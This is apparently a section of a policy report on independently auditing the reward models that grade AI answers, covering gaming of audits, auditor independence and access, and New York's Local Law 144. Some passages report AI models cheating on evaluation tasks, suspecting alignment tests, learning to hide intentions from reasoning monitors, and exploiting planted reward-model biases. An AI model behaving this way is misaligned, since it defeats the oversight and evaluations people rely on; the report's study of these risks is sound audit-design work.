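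New York's ratio of selection rates is a sensible measure here, because a filter selects answers. In this example the ratio is 0.67. The auditor can run the same counterfactual pairs through the filter and count how often it keeps each version. To find preferences that nobody thought to test for, the auditor also needs a sample of the real answers that the filter discarded. Developers may have no other reason to keep those answers, so the law would have to require it. A random 1% would usually be enough and would limit the storage needed.

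A developer could also close a gap by making the grader worse for everyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to test a well-known method of equalising error rates between groups. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served group. In the extreme case, a grader that gave every answer the same score would show no bias at all. The audit report should therefore state how reliably the grader still scores better answers higher. This requires only an ordinary accuracy test alongside the bias tests.

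### Filing only the best result

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company could have published only the higher score. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points.

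A developer could weaken even a well-designed bias test by secretly commissioning several audits and disclosing only a favorable one. If each audit independently has an 80% chance of detecting a particular bias, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five audits will miss it.

A harder problem arises when a company can choose among several graders. Chou and colleagues found that ordinary choices in building a model, such as its settings and random starting point, can change individual decisions with little effect on accuracy. Models within 1% of the reference model's error score could reverse the decision for 12.8% of applicants in one set of credit data and 48.5% in a much smaller set. Further checks, including the impact ratio from Local Law 144, reduced these figures only to 9.3% and 35.0%. An auditor given all the code and data for the chosen model would not learn from them that the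 company had picked it from hundreds.

These were small models for tables of data, so the percentages are weak evidence about reward models. A developer that trains 30 reward models and uses the least biased one is also not necessarily cheating. If the difference is real, it is doing what the law is meant to encourage. If the chosen model merely had good luck on the test pairs, it will show its usual bias on new ones. The auditor should therefore test it on pairs that were not used to choose it.

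The solution for audits is to register every run before it starts, with its attributes, sample size and method of analysis, and to report all the results. US drug trials already require researchers to commit to their statistical analyses in advance. But Chou and colleagues found no such requirement in 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models. They consider registration best suited to one-off analyses, and recommend dated versions for models that companies update continuously. A grader audit could use both, since the grader changes but each audit is a single analysis.

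Registration takes little effort, but requiring it for every test could lead developers to run fewer internal experiments, which are often the quickest way to find a fault. The duty to register should cover every test by an outside auditor, including those the developer cancels halfway, and any internal result the developer cites in its defence.

Reporting repeated runs also shows how much the results vary by chance. In Tomar's study, hiding some of the demographic data changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the repeats also drew partly different data. An auditor who reports that a repair halved a grader's bias should also report how much the measured bias varies between runs without the repair.

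Few of these countermeasures have had a real trial, and none of the trials below involved a reward model.

| Countermeasure | Closest thing to a trial |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint tying the audited model to its use | A prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, which covers a finished model but not training logs |
| Prompts drawn by the auditor from training records | New York's use of historical hiring data, without a guarantee that the auditor chooses the sample |
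| Secret tests | Simulations by Godinot and colleagues, and the confidential test data in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues |
| Random choice of dates or saved versions | No clear example in AI auditing |
| Testing every stage, including filters | The study of Barcelona's employment agency, which covers hiring stages but not training data |
| Registering and reporting every run | US drug trials |

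## Choosing the auditor and giving access

The safeguards against gaming help only if the auditor is willing to report an unwelcome result and can see enough to find one. New York City's hiring law leaves both conditions largely to the companies involved.

### Who may audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's rule requires the auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The audit fee doesn't count as a stake, so employers choose and pay their own auditors, whom nobody accredits.

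The rules are also vague about access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In an example from New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the employer asks the tool's vendor for an audit. The vendor gives the auditor records from several employers, so the company whose product is being audited supplies the evidence.

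Three firms produced most of the published audit reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20%, and BABL AI about 16%, which together would be roughly 25 of the 44 reports. AI Audits USA, which sells these audits, relays these shares from the study by Gerchick and colleagues on its web page *Local Law 144 statistics*.

### What the auditors said about their work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) invited 42 people working under the law, starting with firms that had published audits, and interviewed 16 between July and December 2023. Some of those firms declined, and some of the researchers belonged to groups that had lobbied the city over its rules, so the account is partial. But many interviewees were criticising a law that brought them business, which makes their complaints more credible.

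Getting data was the main practical problem. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data. One interviewee called vendors "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and described having to be aggressive with them. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. Some clients shared little until the first results showed a problem. Others had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One client that hadn't recorded sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

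The city's guidance barely covered sampling. An auditor acting in bad faith, one interviewee said, could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried them out, some advised on fixing the problems found, and some certified that others had done an audit properly. Several offered more than one of these services. One said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought was incompatible with independence. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which they considered independent enough.

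Two interviewees worried that the fee threatened auditors' independence. Two others said broader consulting paid better than audits. An auditor who hopes to win a larger consulting contract has a reason to please the client even if the audit fee is fixed. Interviewees described resistance and denial from clients more than outright demands to change a result, but few auditors would volunteer that they had given in to such a demand.

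A law on graders could avoid the access problem by barring developers from using purchased graders that the auditor can't test. It could also bar auditors from selling advice to a developer whose graders they audit. The developer could still pay another firm for help preparing for the audit or fixing its graders.

### When the client stops paying

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire their own auditors since 1996. The rules were much stricter than New York's. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and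 auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
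- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution, so stricter qualifications alone would have achieved little.

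Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the source of payment influenced the ratings.

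The repeat checks should work even better for reward models than for industrial plants. A plant's pollution varies from week to week, but a saved reward model gives the same text the same score, so a second auditor can rerun the first auditor's test exactly. This would catch false figures but not a weak test, so the second auditor should also write new test pairs for a few attributes.

### Four ways to choose and pay

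| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hires and pays | Quick to arrange | An auditor who finds faults may lose future work |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and a levy on developers pays | The developer can't replace a strict auditor | The regulator has to judge competence and set a fair fee |
| A public body does the audit | The auditor has no clients to please | Scarce staff, and political influence over what they test |
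| An insurer pays | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a serious risk | Flattery or a mild slant may never lead to a claim |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss all four arrangements but endorse none, because there is so little evidence. They do want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Their contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which carry out assessments of this kind and so have an interest in the outcome.

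They also point out that a common safeguard would be hard to apply to frontier AI. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI has few developers, and even an auditor with six equal clients would earn about 17% of its fees from each. A levy avoids this dependence on individual clients because the money comes from a single fund, but auditors might then try to please the regulator.

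The levy need not be large. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's heavier duties begin.

Staff are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo had about 15 to 20 employees. An attribute audit could draw on a wider pool of people, because it depends as much on statistics, linguistics and survey design as on knowledge of dangerous capabilities.

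Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones, partly because a government could open investigations for political reasons. This is a serious worry for tests of political slant, because a governing party could pick an auditor it expected to find bias against its own views, and then demand a correction. Choosing at random from an approved list would make this harder, provided the government didn't also control the list.

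On this evidence, a drafter should copy the Gujarat package as closely as possible, with auditors assigned at random from an approved list, a fixed fee paid from a levy, and a second auditor who repeats part of the work. Linking pay to accuracy could wait until regulators know how well auditors' results agree.

### Other ties that compromise an auditor

National policy has the same gap. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the government required it, but the objection is sound, as New York's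 in-house audits show.

Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start work and to undergo independent quality review. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Strict versions of these rules could exclude much of the available talent, because many experts hold shares in AI companies, often private ones whose shares are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these experts do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without those ties.

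Companies that sell preference data know a great deal about how reward models go wrong, but they also have a conflict of interest, because an audit might trace a bias to their own labellers. They should not audit any reward model trained on data that they or a direct competitor supplied.

### Which assurance level reaches a reward model

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how confident an outsider can be in the conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and time and relies less on the company's own statements. Their list of things an auditor might need to see ranges from model weights to board minutes but does not include reward models, so the last column of the table is an inference from the access each level gives.

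| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | Would it reach a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of the model, and company statements about training | No |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, part of the training data, staff interviews | Partly, if the logs include scores |
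| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inside of every model, the training data, and anything else the auditor asks for | Yes |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if the developer tried to hide it |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. If a law simply required "level 2", auditors might never get a grader to test, while "level 3" audits may not yet be possible.

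However, most of the third level's difficulty has little to do with graders. That level includes continuous monitoring of a developer's models and an account of all its computing power, to reveal training runs it hasn't disclosed. An auditor can score 60,000 answers with a saved reward model without either. A drafter should therefore name the graders, logs and configuration files that the auditor must see, and use the levels to describe how much confidence the result deserves. At the second level, for example, the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

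### What developers have offered

Developers see a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of that industry body use outside assessors "where appropriate" and choose the timing and depth of the assessments. Assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply missing expertise. For a grader, that could mean rerunning the developer's counterfactual pairs, writing new ones, or bringing in speakers of a dialect.

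The Forum focuses mainly on severe dangers such as biological weapons and excludes regulatory compliance from its scope. It suggests that confirming the developer's tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. A grader that rewards flattery does not cross any such threshold, so under this approach it would probably get the lightest check, if any.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly which claim they are testing, describe their set-up and check for anything that could distort the result. It covers claims about a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how it compares with other models. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or a model's tendencies, which would include flattery and political slant. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to models' written reasoning since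 GPT-5, but the playbook does not offer access to the graders.

OpenAI's examples show how much an evaluator can miss by looking only at scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. In another test, Apollo found little sign that GPT-5.5 was deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected it was in an alignment test, so the result deserved less trust.

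### How much access the auditor needs

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sends its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the scores. This is cheap and doesn't expose the grader's weights. But the developer sees every test and could alter the scores, and the auditor can't easily follow up on an odd result. This arrangement suits the routine checks at each checkpoint better than it suits a full audit.

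If the auditor can query the grader directly, it can choose each test based on the result of the last one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy relied on this in the search that led them from spelling mistakes to triple spaces. The auditor can also measure reward gaps, compare them with the spread of ordinary scores and test the effect of a factual error. But it still can't tell whether a bias came from the labellers or from the base model.

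The auditor needs the weights and the preference data to answer that question. It can then examine the labellers' choices, run the relabelling experiment described earlier and compute the grader's fingerprint itself. If the developer uses direct preference optimisation, the auditor needs the preference data from the start, because there is no reward model to query.

A full audit should normally let the auditor at least query the reward model directly. The law could also grant access to weights and preference data when a gap exceeds its threshold, and in a random share of other audits, so that developers couldn't count on withholding them. At any level of access, the auditor also needs the training run's configuration files, including the drift penalty. These files can be commercially sensitive, but they are short enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon.

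### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and auditors have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let P be what one party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other. They call it a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

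P(developer) ∩ R(auditor) and P(auditor) ∩ R(developer)

The auditor may need human preference data, which is expensive to collect, and training methods, which are valuable to competitors. Training data can also contain material that exposes the developer to copyright claims.

The second is less obvious, because a developer has no legitimate need to read the auditor's test pairs. But it does need assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what it sees. The simplest way to get this is to watch everything the auditor does, which also shows the developer the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such a detection method, since it usually knows when a test is taking place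 and controls the system under test.

In most outside evaluations, the evaluator sends queries to a service that the developer runs. Some developers promise not to keep these queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used a "semi-private" set of questions to test OpenAI's o3 model and held back the fully private set.

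Bucknall and colleagues considered three remedies. A neutral intermediary could oversee the whole process, if both sides trusted it. Cryptography could in principle prove that nobody had logged the queries, but they knew of no working method. Shielded hardware was the most developed option, although an early demonstration revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests of shielded Nvidia processors with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had covered only small, non-production systems.

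Older methods may be enough for now. When companies merge, "clean teams" read confidential files and take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. An auditor could work similarly, using a computer at the developer's premises that is disconnected from the developer's network. The developer would load the grader, the auditor would load the test pairs, and neither could copy the other's files. Only summary figures would leave the room, after the developer had checked them for trade secrets. A technician from the regulator would then wipe the machine.

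Full access is practical for a reward model with eight billion parameters, which fits on a single graphics processor. It is harder when the grader is the frontier model itself, as with DeepSeek-V4, because full access would expose the developer's most valuable asset and require a much larger machine. For such graders, direct queries on a computer that the regulator supervises may be the most access that is reasonable.

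Secrecy can also make an audit worse. After one evaluation, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators, now known as METR, find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. The developer can give most of that help by explaining how its graders work before the auditor writes the tests.

A developer may still refuse to hand something over. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it can walk away from a voluntary agreement, but they also warn that a badly drafted legal duty could force it to weaken its security. Brundage and colleagues suggest a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an adverse conclusion if a company withholds evidence without adequate justification. For graders, the audit report could record that the developer had not shown that the component was free of the bias in question. An independent arbiter would have to settle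 disputes quickly, or developers could use them to delay the audit.

### What Redwood could conclude from a document

A 2026 case shows how much an outsider can learn from a developer's written account. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to some graders used in training, which raised the concern that training might teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI shared a draft report with Redwood Research, which then wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

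OpenAI argued that little harm had resulted. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant to check this measure but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts.

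The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The reasoning might change a grader's score in only 1% of cases, and this would be hard to detect because two versions of a grader with slightly different prompts might disagree in 3% of cases anyway. Over a very large training run, even a weak pressure could teach a model to leave certain things out.

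That depends partly on how much training took place, and OpenAI withheld that figure as commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff also said that one of the reviewer's scenarios was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, which is a benefit of outside review. Even so, the reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

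The reviewer also asked for a specific number, the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This is almost exactly the scaled reward gap that an attribute audit measures. An auditor with direct access to the graders could have scored a few thousand answers both ways and calculated it without asking OpenAI. (Redwood wants to do more reviews of this kind, so it had some reason to stay on good terms with the company, though the review doesn't read as if it held back.)

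### Testing auditors with planted biases

A regulator that keeps a list of approved auditors needs a way to decide who belongs on it. Degrees and years of experience are weak evidence in such a new field. A better test is to plant biases in a model and see whether the auditor finds them, as Anthropic did with four teams in 2025.

The marking should be strict. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated investigator was told to look for a hidden preference but not what it was. It succeeded only if its final report named the preference, such as one for owls or the soft drink Fanta, and it failed if it concluded only that the model seemed biased. An auditor testing a grader would similarly have to report, for example, that the grader favours answers that praise the user's expertise, and roughly by how much.

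The way someone plants a bias also affects how easy it is to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small language models into which other researchers had trained harmless quirks, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool found the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Clumsy training had damaged some of the models and made their quirks harder for the tool to detect. Another training method made quirks too easy to find because it left obvious traces in the models' internal activity. An auditor could therefore pass or fail because of how the examiner built the test.

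Wang, Bau and Wallace also built a more realistic set, with biases that a medical model might pick up. One model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. They tested each bias on matched cases with and without the patient detail that should trigger it. To limit the damage, they recommend training with DPO and then blending the altered model's weights with the original's.

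These were language models, but an examiner can plant a bias in a reward model in much the same way. The examiner changes the labels on some preference data so that, say, confident answers win more often, then retrains the model. Before using the model, the examiner checks that the bias is present and appears only where intended, and that the model still judges ordinary answers as well as before.

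Suppose the regulator gives each candidate ten graders, each altered to have a bias, and requires the candidate to identify at least eight of the biases correctly. An auditor who finds 90% of such biases on average would pass about 93% of the time, compared with 38% for one who finds 70% and 5% for one who finds half. The biases should vary in strength, since a grader that always prefers the longer answer is easy to spot.

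Wrong answers need a penalty too, or an auditor could pass by listing every attribute it can think of. The original reward model will have had biases of its own, so the examiner should test each finding other than the planted bias on new pairs and penalise only those that fail.

A good result shows that the auditor can find a bias, but lack of ability was not the problem in Gujarat. The regulator could therefore repeat the test unannounced during real audits, by placing an altered grader among a developer's saved versions. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector reports it. The developer would have to cooperate and keep the test secret from the auditor, which is a weakness if the two are on friendly terms. To avoid this, the developer could give the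 regulator's technician a copy of the grader and never learn which version came back altered.

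## Publishing results and enforcing the duty

Even a careful, independent audit achieves little if nobody reads the result or acts on it. Local Law 144 relied on job applicants to read the results and on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to act on their complaints, but neither part worked well.

### Scattered and overwritten reports

Employers must post a summary of their latest audit in the employment section of their website. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the summary must include the date of the audit, the source of its data, the number of people of unknown race or sex, and the applicant numbers, rates and impact ratios for each group. Employers must also say when they began using the tool. They can link to another website that has this information instead of posting it on their own.

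Gerchick and colleagues found no place where the city collects these summaries, so they had to search careers pages, individual job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. The reports were a mix of PDFs, slide presentations and web pages, and the researchers had to copy some of the tables by hand. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

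In 2024, as the first audits expired after a year, employers and auditors began overwriting the old reports with new ones at the same web addresses. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, so they dropped it from their study. Overwriting is probably legal, because the law asks employers to publish only the most recent audit. Suppose women's impact ratio was 0.70 in the first report and 0.85 in the second. A reader who saw only the second would not know that there had been a problem, or whether the employer had since repaired the tool, changed auditors or pooled its records with other companies'.

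Losing old audit reports would be especially harmful for reward models, because a developer may replace a reward model several times while a product trained with the first version stays in use. Readers need the report on the version used to train the product, which may not be the latest version.

### Why applicants rarely complained

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP received very few complaints about hiring tools in the two years after enforcement began. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number as two. For comparison, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 job applications in one year.

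The way the law works explains the two complaints better than near-universal compliance does. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and to explain the suspected violation. Yet employers don't have to name the tool in the notice they send to applicants. They only have to state that they will use one, which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, and how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. An applicant who received no notice would know even less. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 avoids the naming problem by requiring employers to disclose the tool's trade name.

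An applicant also sees only one decision, so a woman whom a tool rejects cannot tell whether it rejects other women unusually often. She has little to gain from complaining, because the rule does not require the employer to provide the alternative process she may request, and the law's fines are civil penalties, not compensation. *Null Compliance* concludes that ordinary job seekers gained little from the law because the audits were hard to find and use.

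Chatbot users would be in an even weaker position because they see only the trained model's answers. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but that change was large and sudden. Nobody could tell from a few conversations that a reward model had made answers slightly worse for speakers of one dialect.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's complaint hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached DCWP, and the vendor's post says that three of 12 calls got through. With so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even 43% would be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints.

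*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that hotline staff told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They wrote it for DCI Consulting, one of the main sellers of these audits, which would benefit from stricter enforcement.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. These problems were unproven, and one company may account for several. Still, ordinary differences of opinion are unlikely to explain such a large gap. DCWP had a formal workbook for these reviews and had arranged for expert help from the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding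 whether companies had broken the law.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. The city was supposed to check the audits, but it relied on outsiders to find them, taking the companies' names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose researchers had searched for posted audits. The list therefore included only companies that had published something, and left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, which had published nothing.

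### What the city has done since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking of cases and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to consult the technology office, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools.

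However, DCWP refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. If DCWP keeps its promises, it should handle complaints much better, but an employer that posts nothing and attracts no complaint would face little more risk of enforcement than before.

Soon afterwards, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a busy first few months of action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but no case involving a hiring algorithm. DCWP won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against one employment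 agency, but for charging job seekers illegal fees. The warning letters it sent to other businesses that February were also about fees.

Hiring tools have since received more attention. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes DCWP's larger budget, additional staff and new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DCWP is now better equipped to look for employers that have posted nothing, but a law firm's advice is not evidence that the agency has started looking.

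In July 2026 the city's rules website still listed the rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, with no amendment, although vendors have an interest in making 2026 sound like a turning point. A month later, DCWP's page about the law still gave 5 July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin". The clearest official step on hiring tools is City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

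### Fines that few employers had reason to expect

New York City's law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a new violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. A year of daily use without a valid audit could cost an employer up to $546,500, and failing to notify 1,000 candidates could add about $1.5 million.

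Many employers would find these sums painful, but few had reason to expect a fine. If an employer put its chance of paying the full $546,500 at 1%, the expected cost would be only about $5,500. Obeying the law could cost far more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, Wright and colleagues warned that an audit showing bias could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise a company that breaking the audit law is "less risky" than publishing one. They also suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the rest.

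Fines of this size would matter very little to a frontier developer. A full year of fines at the maximum daily rate would equal about 0.1% of California's $500 million revenue threshold. That is about half the estimated price of a moderately thorough frontier AI audit, so paying the fines would be cheaper than commissioning the audit.

A fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the breach saves. Suppose that skipping an audit saves a developer $5 million in fees and delays. If the regulator catches half of such breaches, the fine must be more than $10 million. If the regulator catches one in a hundred, it must be more than $500 million, which is the yearly revenue of a developer at California's threshold. A law can set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does, but it also has to make detection likely.

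### How much to publish

A law could require developers to publish the full audit report, to publish a summary and send the full report to a regulator, or to send the report only to the regulator.

Outsiders can best check an audit when it is published in full. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much missing data might change New York's results only because many reports included the number of missing applicants. For reward models, a full report would contain the test pairs, every score, the weights of the graders and the drift penalty.

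Some of that material is a genuine trade secret, and even a few averages can give it away. Take the earlier example in which one grader scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a blunt one and another scores it 0.8 points above. If the report also says that the flattering answer is 0.11 points behind on the combined score, a competitor can find the first grader's weight, w:

−0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = −0.11, so w = 0.7

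Dividing each gap by the spread of its own grader's scores hides the exact weights. A competitor could still estimate each grader's influence, but this seems a small loss for the developer because the estimate reveals little about how to build a good grader.

People might also exploit published findings. A job applicant who reads that a screening tool favours a certain phrase can add it to a CV. Chatbot users have less opportunity, because they can't submit answers to the grader, but some findings could still help them. If an audit finds that a grader rewards dangerous medical instructions whenever the user claims to be a nurse, the trained model may well have learned to give them, and publication would tell people what to claim. The regulator should be able to withhold such a finding until the developer has repaired the fault, up to a fixed limit such as 90 days.

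Future models could also learn about reward-model biases from audit reports posted online, if the reports end up in their training data. In a replication of Anthropic's auditing experiment, the model learned about such biases from training documents, but exploited them only after further training. The risk is speculative, and developers can reduce it by filtering the reports out of training data.

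The main practical danger is that developers will train their reward models to pass the test, so the regulator should publish test pairs only after auditors have stopped using them. Outsiders could then judge whether the pairs were fair, and developers would gain little by training on them.

Reporting only to the regulator would avoid most of these risks, but outsiders could not check the auditor or the regulator. Outside checks mattered in New York, where DCWP looked at 32 published audits and missed most of the potential problems. The Comptroller could presumably have demanded confidential files, but university researchers and civil-liberties lawyers were studying the published audits well before the Comptroller reported, and DCWP took its list of companies from their work. Secrecy is especially dangerous for tests of political slant, because a government could press a developer to change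 its grader without the public knowing what the audit had found.

A public summary with a full report to the regulator is the best of the three options. It keeps test pairs and exact settings private but still lets journalists, researchers and business customers compare developers and follow changes over time. The main risk is a flattering selection of results, so the auditor should write the summary in a fixed format and the regulator should confirm that it matches the full report. A few outside researchers should also be able to read full reports under a duty of confidentiality.

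Developers would still fear lawsuits. Connecticut's new law requires notices instead of audits, but Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims. A law on graders could similarly let developers cite their audits and repairs in their defence, but it should not protect a developer that found a bias and ignored it.

### A model public summary

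The table shows what a summary might look like for an imaginary developer with two graders. **All of its figures are invented.**

| Component and version | Attribute tested | Pairs | Gap, with 95% interval | Tests not run | Changes since the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model 4.2 | Flattery | 1,500 | +0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | Languages other than English | Retrained as version 4.3; new audit due |
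| Preference model 4.2 | User's race | 3,000 | 1.1 points (0.2 to 2.0) | Race suggested by a name | Retrained as version 4.3; new audit due |
| Rubric judge 2.0 | Flattery | 1,500 | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) | Languages other than English | None |
| Rubric judge 2.0 | User's dialect | 0 | Not measured | The whole test, for lack of fluent reviewers | Test planned for next quarter |
| Both graders combined | Flattery | 1,500 | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | Languages other than English | Out of date, since it used version 4.2 |

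The flattery gaps are measured in standard deviations of the grader's scores for ordinary answers, and a positive gap means that the grader gives flattering answers higher scores. The race figure is how many percentage points more often changing the user's race changed the preferred answer than a neutral paraphrase did.

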